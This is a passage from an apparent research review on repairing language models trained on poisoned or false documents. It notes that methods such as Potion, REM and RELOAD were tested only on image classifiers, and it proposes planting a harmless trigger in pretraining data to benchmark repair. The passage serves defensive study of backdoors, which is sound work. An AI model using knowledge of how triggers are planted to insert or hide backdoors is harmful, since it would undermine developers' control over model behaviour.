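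Goel and colleagues varied the fraction of bad images that was identified, but none of these studies does the same with false or poisoned documents. Potion, REM and RELOAD, the methods designed for incomplete lists, have been tested for correction only on image classifiers. Running the same benchmark on a current language model would be difficult because the usual comparison, with a model retrained without the bad data, would take as much compute as the original training. Gaperon suggests a design that needs less compute. If developers added several hundred documents with a harmless trigger to the data before training, researchers could give a repair method a tenth of them and measure how often the trigger still worked.
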